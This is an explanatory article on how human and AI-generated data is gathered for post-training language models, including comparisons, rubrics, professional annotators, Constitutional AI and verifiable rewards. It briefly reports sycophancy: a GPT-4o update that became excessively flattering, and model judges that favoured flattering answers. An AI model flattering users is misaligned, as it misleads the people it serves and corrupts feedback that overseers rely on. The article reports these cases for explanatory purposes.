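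Annotators can also have a language model make their comparisons, which is presumably why NVIDIA's later guidelines banned language models but allowed search engines. The developer then gets AI feedback that it believes is human, and the errors may follow a different pattern from human errors. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

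## How did the annotators' task change as models improved?

Annotators comparing responses for Llama 2 had a harder job in the last weekly batches than in the first. As the model improved, Touvron and colleagues saw the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rise dramatically, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. A good answer is easy to tell from a bad one, but two fluent, complete answers to the same question may differ very little.

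These near-ties were hard to learn from. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch and checked how often its helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice in the helpfulness data:

| Annotator's rating of the winner | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to annotators' subjectivity and to the small details that distinguish similar responses. Annotators also agreed with one another less often when the responses were similar.

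Suppose 90% of people would prefer one response to another. A single annotator will then pick the more popular response 90% of the time, and the majority of three annotators will pick it 97% of the time. If only 55% of people would prefer it, a single annotator will pick it only 55% of the time, and a developer would need about 270 annotators for the majority to be right 95% of the time. In training, most of the updates from such choices cancel out. Even knowing the exact percentage would be of little use, since it would only show that the two responses are about equally good.

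However, some responses rated as near-ties differ in quality. Two solutions to a maths problem can look equally convincing when only one is right, and an annotator who can't find the mistake will mark the pair "unsure". Developers therefore needed responses that differed more and annotators who could see differences that are easy to miss on a quick reading.

### Harder prompts

Meta gave its annotators a curriculum, starting with fairly simple prompts for the first Llama 2 model and moving gradually to more complex ones meant to teach the model new skills. The reward model's scores for responses fell from batch to batch, which Touvron and colleagues take as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. This evidence is only suggestive, because a reward model's scores are not strictly comparable across prompts.

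The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Touvron and colleagues say they deliberately collected longer conversations, but the average number of turns barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.3, so longer messages probably explain most of the growth. By the last batch, annotators had almost twice as much to read per example, and the responses they compared were more likely to be about equally good.

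Meta did something similar for its next family of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators taught the model to use tools such as a search engine and a Python interpreter. They started with single requests, moved on to conversations, and finished with data analysis that took several steps. For maths, Meta identified the model's weak skills and asked people to write prompts that required them. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA sampled some of the prompts for their public comparisons from real chats, by topic and complexity, instead of relying on annotators to invent difficult ones.

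### Editing the winner

A harder prompt makes a clear difference between two responses more likely but doesn't guarantee one. For Llama 3, Meta also added an editing step. Annotators chose between two responses, rated how strongly they preferred the winner, and could then improve it by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix. If they did, the edited response ranked first, the original winner second and the loser last. Meta discarded pairs that annotators rated as similar, though it had kept such pairs for Llama 2. It didn't publish the number of comparisons or edits.

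An annotator's edits can teach a model something that neither original response could. If two stories about the Moon landing both claim that the Moon has no gravity, choosing between them doesn't show the model that the claim is wrong, but correcting the preferred story does.

Meta's annotators also worked on tool use one message at a time. To answer one request, a model may write a search query, read the results and draw a conclusion, so a choice between two finished answers wouldn't show which step went wrong. At each step, the annotator picked the better of two possible messages, or edited one if both had major problems. That message became part of the conversation, and the model continued from there. Annotators could not rank or edit what the tools returned. Meta had first fine-tuned the model on machine-generated examples of basic tool use, so annotators had fewer edits to make.

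*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) breaks editing into even smaller steps. Annotators highlight the passages they like and dislike and explain why, and the model rewrites the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite and the version before it form a comparison, so four disliked passages give four comparisons, each about a single change. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these comparisons worked better than training it on ordinary choices between two responses, and it required very little extra work from annotators. Part of the advantage may come from the quality of the preferred responses, since the final rewrite was often better than anything the model produced directly.

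### Marking each step of a solution

In maths solutions, as in long tool-use sessions, one mistake can spoil an otherwise good answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI had annotators judge individual steps instead of whole solutions. The model wrote each solution with one step per line, and an annotator marked each line in order as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but misleading.

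Annotators stopped labeling a solution at its first mistake. The later steps depend on a false premise, so labels on them would be hard to interpret. Stopping also kept the effort closer to that of judging the solution as a whole. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution.

OpenAI also chose which solutions annotators saw, looking for ones that the current reward model rated highly even though their final answers were wrong. Each contained at least one mistake that the reward model had not detected, whereas most of a strong model's obvious failures add nothing new to a reward model's training. Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

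The reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25, and the step probabilities show which step was responsible. The researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used different methods to pick one solution per problem. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

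The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap of about six points isn't purely the effect of step labels. Smaller experiments with matched data also favoured step labels, but in those a large reward model supplied the labels rather than people. Step labels are expensive, and for maths, developers have since turned mainly to automatic checks of the final answer. Step labels remain relevant where no such check exists and one mistake can make a long answer wrong.

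### Reading with a model's critique at hand

Mistakes in computer code can be just as hard to spot. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. Annotators took working code, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as if they had found it during a review. Models then wrote critiques of the altered code, and annotators compared them. Because the annotators knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique mentioned it, which is much easier than reviewing unfamiliar code. OpenAI used these comparisons to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF.

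On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, annotators preferred the critic model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", mostly in non-code tasks. That result directly measures the problem behind some near-ties, which is that annotators missed errors.

The critic models also reported bugs that didn't exist. An annotator who trusts such a critique may reject a correct answer, which is worse than having no help. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, and OpenAI said their reviews were better than those of unassisted people about 60% of the time. This advantage is modest, and it depends on people being able to check the critic's claims. An annotator can check a reported bug on a particular line,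 but may need to be a lawyer to check a complaint that a legal argument overlooks an important precedent.

### Written feedback from specialists

For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA divided specialist annotators into two groups. Annotators in the first group each wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful a response was and why. As with HelpSteer2, NVIDIA collected several judgments of each response and kept the three that agreed most. Annotators in the second group then edited the response to address the feedback and summarised their changes.

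More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries took part. Those who judged science and coding responses needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer. The dataset has feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461, and more than half of each comes from specialists in science, code or languages other than English. NVIDIA sent only middling responses for editing, to exclude those that needed either no changes or a complete rewrite.

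At first, many editors changed whatever they personally thought was wrong instead of following the feedback. These edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting text is easier than writing it. Good edits to code added 782 characters on average, probably for comments, explanations and unusual cases that the original code didn't handle.

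A model trained to imitate the edits often returned the original response unchanged. This was probably because editors usually left the opening of a response alone, so copying the original predicted most of the tokens correctly. NVIDIA countered this with comparisons in which a good edit was preferred to either an unchanged copy or an edit that ignored the feedback. These comparisons taught the model to make the kind of edit that the demonstrations had shown it.

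NVIDIA used the data to train one model to criticise drafts and another to revise them. In March 2025, a system of this kind built on 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult user prompts. The system produced many drafts, critiques and revisions for each prompt to reach that score. DeepSeek R1 scored 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 90.4. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones.

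### Rubrics

Written feedback applies to one response. If the model writes a different answer tomorrow, an annotator has to start again. A rubric avoids this by stating in advance what any good answer to a prompt must do. An expert writes the prompt, an ideal answer and a list of criteria, and gives each criterion a number of points. A grader, usually a language model, then checks a response against each criterion. A common way to calculate the score is:

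$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{total of all positive points}}$$

Criteria for faults carry negative points, so they reduce the numerator but don't count towards the maximum. Here is an invented rubric for the Moon landing prompt, applied to the two responses and the demonstration from the beginning:

| Criterion | Points | Response 1 | Response 2 | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
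| Tells the child that people travelled to the Moon | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Uses only words and ideas that a six-year-old can follow | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions that the astronauts came home | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes a false claim about the Moon | -4 | -4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.4** | **0.0** | **1.0** |

Response 1 still scores higher than Response 2, but the rubric also shows why it is a mediocre answer. Correcting the claim about gravity would raise its score to 0.8. The scores depend on the expert's weights. If a false claim carried -8 points, both responses would score zero, and the scores would no longer reflect the annotator's original preference.

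In one public example, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025). The dataset is meant for testing models rather than training them, but rubrics for training have the same form.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with preference-based rewards in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. One model turned each user instruction into a checklist, and another scored responses on every item, sometimes with the help of a small program. The researchers removed near-ties by keeping the pairs of responses that differed most on at least one item, then trained Qwen2.5 7B on those pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained it on pairs chosen by existing reward models trained on preference data.

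Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The model gained about 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and 3 on Arena Hard. Checklists suit tests made up of explicit requirements, so the smaller gain on Arena Hard is perhaps a better guide to general use. The experiment supports the checklist format, but it doesn't show how much an expert's rubric adds, because no experts wrote these checklists.

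Near-ties are also a problem with rubrics. If all of a model's responses to a prompt satisfy every criterion, they all score 1.0, so none is better than expected and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same is true if every response scores zero. A rubric is therefore useful only if the model handles the prompt well some of the time but not always, and such prompts become harder to write as models improve.

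### Professionals as annotators

Writing these prompts and rubrics has become paid work for people in many occupations. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for *You Could Be Next* (2026). Many worked for Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to produce training data. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and its competitors include Surge AI and Scale AI.

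A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya joined hundreds of others who wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading checklists, or rubrics. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Some people grade rubrics instead of writing them, and others write out every step they took to reach an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The job advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered a starting rate of $45 an hour. At that rate, a four-hour task would cost $180 in wages, more than ten times the highest outside estimate for one Llama 2 comparison. However, a developer can use one rubric to grade thousands of responses, while a comparison covers only two.

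Many projects ask for "stumpers", prompts that the current model fails. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or language, and she or he managed only one in a good week. The other workers had the same trouble, and the project soon ended. Llama 2's annotators had faced an early form of this problem when they wrote harder prompts to keep ahead of the model.

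A short prompt also leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult, such as finding the relevant facts in old emails and conflicting documents. Mercor therefore has groups of lawyers, consultants or bankers build simulated workplaces. Each group plays a team in its own profession, with email accounts, calendars and chat, and produces a hundred or more documents about an invented project. In one case, a mining company was considering entering the data-center business. Another group then looks for tasks in the simulation that the model can't do, and writes the ideal answers and rubrics. Workers saw a reference to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be many of these workplaces.

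Pay varies widely. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some professionals earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, reports that Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, and that Surge offered up to $1,000 to startup chief executives and venture capitalists. Advertised rates don't show what most people earn or how many hours they work. Dzieza found a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and thousands of people who labeled Instagram videos for $21 an hour until Mercor ended the project and offered them the same work at $16.

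The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. People who work only some days would earn more on the days they do. If the total, which comes from Mercor, is right, daily payments have more than doubled since Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that they were over $1.5 million.

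Projects often end without warning. Katya's first one paused after two days and never resumed. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay featured by Longreads, says she was hired for and then fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. This happens partly because developers buy data in batches. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch from chemists, checks whether training on it helps, and may then want only organic chemists, or biologists, or nothing more. A Mercor spokeswoman told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Workers have filed three class-action lawsuits arguing that Mercor controls them too closely to treat them as independent contractors.

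These conditions probably affect the data as well as the workers. Dzieza spoke to a retail expert whose time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that tracked her time and asked chatbots for prompts the model would fail on, then asked another chatbot to make the text sound more human. Futurism reports that Mercor told the Wall Street Journal it had caught contractors using AI to rate AI responses. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who trained OpenAI's models being dismissed for using AI.

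Non-specialists are also in demand. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a recruiting email that Mercor sent the science writer John Horgan in November 2026. Mercor wanted "generalists" to write prompts and reference answers and to grade models on general reasoning. So annotators still do versions of the two original tasks, writing answers and judging them, alongside the newer ones.

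### Users as annotators

Companies with chat products can also collect comparisons from their users, without recruiting annotators. ChatGPT occasionally asks a user to choose between two responses to the same message. The user knows what the message meant and may know more about the subject than any annotator the company could hire. But nobody pays users to read carefully, and some will click on either response just to continue.

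The usual checks don't work here. A company can't slip in test questions with known answers, because users write their own prompts, and it can't ask people to judge the same pair repeatedly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from models of different strength. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's responses more often than not, while careless ones will choose each model about half the time. If $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among fully attentive users, and $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then:

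$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of the time among attentive users. Someone who picks it 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The software estimates every user's attentiveness and keeps only the choices of users above some threshold. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

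The estimate needs many choices from each person. A user who clicks at random will still pick the stronger model at least 14 times out of 20 in about 6% of cases, and so look fully attentive. This mistake is very unlikely with 100 choices, but a product that shows comparisons only occasionally may take a long time to collect that many from one user. If the models are so close that an attentive user picks the stronger one only 55% of the time, the software needs about 16 times as many choices to tell that user from a random clicker. The company can avoid this by using a much weaker second model, but then its customers get worse answers and the comparisons are less relevant to its best model.

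The method also assumes that the stronger model has the same advantage with everyone. A careful user who wants very short answers, or who asks about the one subject the weaker model handles well, would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for the users' prompts.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one likely contributor, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Checking users' effort wouldn't have solved this, since even someone who reads two responses closely can prefer the more flattering one.

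## How much of this data do models now produce themselves?

For the open models with the best-documented training data, language models now write nearly all of the demonstrations, and people judge only a minority of the comparisons. People still supply many of the prompts, the reference answers that programs use to check responses, and the rules that model judges apply. The leading closed developers don't publish their mix of human and model work, but the human share may be higher given how much they spend on professional annotators.

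### From 175 tasks to 52,000 instructions

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed how little human writing a developer needs to get started. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and GPT-3 produced the rest in a loop:

1. The software showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 wrote new ones.
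2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a short list of possible answers, and everything else.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and a response for each instruction. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then an input to match. When it wrote the input first, it favoured one answer. For a task about spotting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
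4. The software discarded instructions that were worded too much like existing ones, along with any that mentioned things like images or graphs. The survivors joined the pool for the next round.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were acceptable and 54% of the examples had no faults.

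Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own examples still raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, which measures how closely a response matches the wording of a reference answer. An early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had mostly written irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, and even examples with wrong answers could correct that if they were in the right format. But GPT-3 wrote all the new examples itself, so they could hardly teach it new facts.

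The seeds have had a long life. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used the same 175 tasks to generate 15,000 instructions with small open models.

### Copying a teacher and keeping the best attempt

A developer with access to a stronger model can have it write the responses, a practice researchers call distillation. The model being trained learns to imitate those responses exactly as it would imitate an annotator's.

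Rejection sampling adds a selection step. A model generates many responses to one prompt, a reward model or an automatic check picks the best, and that response becomes a demonstration. The model that generates the responses can be a stronger teacher or the model being trained.

Suppose a model solves a maths problem on 20% of its attempts. It has a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts, so a developer who can recognise a correct solution will nearly always get a good demonstration. If the model succeeds on only 2% of attempts, the chance falls to 28%. Rejection sampling can therefore make a model reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, but it offers little on problems it almost never solves.

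Llama 2 is the best-known early case. Touvron and colleagues describe how Meta's 70-billion-parameter model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. Meta also trained the smaller Llama 2 models on the large model's top responses, a form of distillation. At first Meta used only top responses from the previous version, but the third version got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines, so Meta brought back the best responses from earlier versions. The first four versions used no other form of reinforcement learning. Meta's annotators influenced these demonstrations through the comparisons used to train the reward model, but did not write them.

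*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on 2,253,916 demonstrations. Most of them contain a long reasoning trace written by one of two other open models, QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1. A trace can run to about 32,000 tokens, and twenty traces of that length would contain as much text as all of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

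There are far fewer different problems than demonstrations. One collection of maths problems supplies 752,997 demonstrations but repeats each problem 16 times with different workings, which implies about 47,000 problems. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each task in one programming set, and the institute kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with exact requirements, small programs removed every response that broke a requirement.

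People wrote some of the prompts, including 76,209 from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, and 6,647 from OpenAssistant. But the institute replaced the OpenAssistant responses, which volunteers had written in 2023, with new ones written by DeepSeek R1.

NVIDIA used several other models to generate training data for its 550-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 3.7 million maths demonstrations from two DeepSeek models and 3.5 million programming demonstrations from GPT-OSS-120B. When models wrote code for graphics chips, NVIDIA compiled and ran each candidate, rejected the incorrect ones and kept the fastest. Conversational responses can't be tested this way, so a reward model chose one of several that GLM-5 wrote for each message. GLM-5 also played the user, following strategies that people had written, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification.

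### Constitutional AI: judging by written principles

To automate comparisons, a developer needs a judge that knows what "better" means. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic wrote 16 short principles about harmful behaviour and had models apply them. The method has six steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. When someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
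2. The software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own response. The model points out that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model revises the response and now advises against the idea. The critique and revision repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revisions, which serve as demonstrations, together with ordinary helpful responses.
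5. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate model reads both, along with a random principle, and gives a probability that each is the better one. One principle asks which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
6. Anthropic trains a reward model on these judgments and then runs reinforcement learning as usual.

Anthropic trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities, so if the judge gave one response an 80% chance of being better, the reward model's target was 80%. This worked much better than rounding each probability to a win or a loss, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly accurate. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and Anthropic got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

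Constitutional AI replaced human labels with AI judgments only for harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI judgments of harmlessness and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, so people still judged 43% of the comparisons. The helpful model that wrote and revised the first responses had also been trained on human feedback. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing examples.

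A short list of principles is much easier to change than a large set of labels. A model that Anthropic trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions and another round of annotation.

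In tests, annotators judged the resulting models less harmful than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models, and the new models almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison favoured the new method, because Anthropic had told the test annotators to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. Annotators had no such instruction when they produced the older human labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of "harmless", which human annotators could have applied too.

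The critiques may matter less than they seem to. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did almost as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first.

### UltraFeedback and the choice of pairs

UltraFeedback used AI judgments for helpfulness as well. GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of models. The usual version of the dataset pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses a copy with 61,135 pairs, nearly as many as OpenAI's annotators produced in thousands of hours for the 2020 summarization project.

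This rule wastes some of the judge's work. The judge reads four responses to produce one pair, and the two responses in that pair may be almost equally good. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tried to pick more useful pairs before asking for a judgment. They had 30 open models respond to each prompt, then used a small reward model to estimate each response's score and how uncertain that estimate was. They used these estimates to choose two responses for the judge, Qwen3 235B, to compare, and updated the reward model with the new judgments after every 64 prompts.

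The two selection methods they introduced both look for a large difference in quality. DRTS draws a random score for each response from its plausible range and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose three responses have estimated scores of 3 ± 0.5, 2 ± 2 and 0 ± 1. The first could beat the third by as much as 4.5 points, but the second could beat the third by 5, so DeltaUCB sends the second and third to the judge. Judging this pair also gives more information about the second response, whose quality was the most uncertain.

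Qwen3 235B then scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers averaged the five possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, instead of using only the digit it wrote. For example, a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4 give a score of 4.6. These fractional scores separate responses that would otherwise tie.

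The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model improved after DPO on each set of pairs, and how much a reward model trained on them improved, in percentage points:

| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two that both look strong | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
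| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Searching for two strong responses did worse than choosing a pair at random. In the strong pairs, the judge gave the preferred responses an average of 4.86 and the rejected ones 4.58, so the model had little to learn from the difference. With DRTS, the averages were 4.75 and 1.97.

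With either of the new methods, DPO needed only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs to beat training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's rule. Reward models trained with the new methods needed about 40,000 pairs, about a third fewer, to match one trained on a full dataset without them.

These savings are in judgments rather than computing, because 30 models had to respond to every prompt. A pool of ten models, the five largest and five smallest, did nearly as well. The average gain depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, where DRTS gained 25.9 points. On grade-school maths it gained 5.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the original pairs. The case for choosing pairs carefully is strong, but the sixfold saving may not hold on tests without an AI judge.

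### Answers that a program can check

Verifiable rewards make comparisons unnecessary for some tasks. In Olmo 3's training, one program checked the final answer to a maths problem against a reference answer, another ran code against tests, and others checked whether a response met each requirement in the prompt. A correct maths answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above average, each wrong one is 0.25 below, and reinforcement learning favours the correct ones. Nobody has to compare the solutions, because the rewards already rank them. As with rubrics, a problem is useless when every response gets the same score, so the institute's software discards it.

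A developer can also reuse the same problems without paying for more labels. The institute extended Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same dataset and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Scores rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on a 2025 maths competition and from 47.6 to 68.1 on a hard test of instruction following, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat.

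NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards matched or beat heavy supervised fine-tuning in every area it tested. According to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), NVIDIA's training set for this stage has 93,244 checkable tasks, including multiple-choice science questions, requests for data in a set format, and programming problems with up to 50 tests each.

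But many important qualities have no such check. A program can confirm that an explanation of the Moon landing is under 60 words, but not that a six-year-old would enjoy it or that every claim in it is true. A program that looks only at the final answer will also accept a correct number from faulty reasoning. And when the institute trained a model only on instruction-following checks, the model met more of the requirements but got worse at general chat.

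The remedy was to mix in chat prompts, which need a judge to score the responses. They make up 21,387 of the 104,869 prompts used in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, about a fifth. Qwen3 32B scored the responses from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer. Rubrics written by experts similarly make it possible to score professional work that no program can mark.

How reliable a check is depends on who or what wrote it. Some of the chat prompts are university-level questions with answers that subject experts wrote for exams. For much of the programming data, models wrote both the tests and a sample solution. The institute kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. If the solution was wrong, this could delete a test that would have caught the mistake.

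### Who wrote and judged the data in current open models?

These are the main counts for the Allen Institute's and NVIDIA's recent models:

| Data | Size | Share that people wrote or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, demonstrations | 2,253,916 | Almost none of the responses |
| Olmo 3 Think, comparisons | 200,000 | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, demonstrations | 2,152,112 | Probably under 10% of the responses |
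| Olmo 3 Instruct, comparisons | 259,922 | None |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, maths and code demonstrations | 7.2 million | None of the responses |
| Nemotron-Cascade, reward model comparisons | 82,000 | About half |

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the institute's model for everyday chat, an upper estimate is that people wrote 9% of the responses. This assumes that people wrote every response in the four most likely sources of human writing: OpenAssistant, FLAN, a multilingual collection called Aya and a set of scientific tasks.

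The institute built Olmo 3 Think's comparisons without a judge. Following Geng and colleagues' work on weak responses, it paired a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. For Olmo 3 Instruct, it combined pairs of this kind with pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

People judged many of the comparisons behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on human-judged comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, along with pairs that NVIDIA generated. For the generated pairs, a stronger model wrote a deliberately bad response, for example by answering a slightly different question, and a weaker model wrote a good one. The reward model therefore couldn't pick the better response just by recognising the stronger model's style. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026)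 still used HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena votes in its RLHF stage, along with synthetic safety data.

Demonstrations now far outnumber comparisons. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators made about 51 comparisons for every demonstration they wrote, while Olmo 3 Think used 11 demonstrations for every comparison. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes an Arabic and English training set with 2.94 million demonstrations and 195,000 comparisons, or about 15 to 1. A model can write millions of long responses, so annotators' writing time no longer limits the number of demonstrations as it did for Meta. Verifiable rewards have also replaced some comparisons.

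### What human data can still add

A model judge is especially prone to errors that don't average out, because it tends to repeat the same mistake in every comparison. The GPT judge in Olmo 3's pipeline tended to prefer longer responses, and the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test chose flattery much more often than people did. Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with people's choices on AlpacaEval 2 only 62.7% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators about as often in 2022, but model judges and human annotators could still make different kinds of errors.

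A developer can correct a bias after finding it. The institute removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the smaller Instruct model's scores after DPO, especially in maths, but raised them after reinforcement learning. But finding such a bias usually requires some human judgments for comparison, and standard benchmarks for judges can mislead. One reward model scored higher than Melikidze and colleagues' judge on RewardBench 2, yet the models they trained on the reward model's scores were significantly worse than those trained on the judge's.

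Loss of variety is a separate problem. The method that always preferred the large Qwen model to the small one gave the best DPO result in Melikidze and colleagues' tests, but a reward model trained on its pairs gained only 10.0 points, against 27.8 for one trained on random pairs. The method also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. The researchers blame the narrow range of its responses, which all came from the same two models. This is a reason to use many different models, and human writing is only one way to add variety. Results were also much worse when the researchers used only the 15 largest models in their pool than when they mixed large and small ones.

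Dependence on a teacher is harder to avoid, although copying a higher-scoring teacher doesn't always help. When the institute fine-tuned an early Olmo 3 Think model on the Qwen3 32B responses in its preference data, the average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. The researchers suspect that these responses were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. DPO on the same responses, with the small model's responses as the rejected ones, raised the score to 72.9, which is consistent with Geng and colleagues' experiments.

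Data generated by teacher models also comes with legal conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026) used an NVIDIA dataset partly generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who releases a model trained on that dataset must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licence terms.

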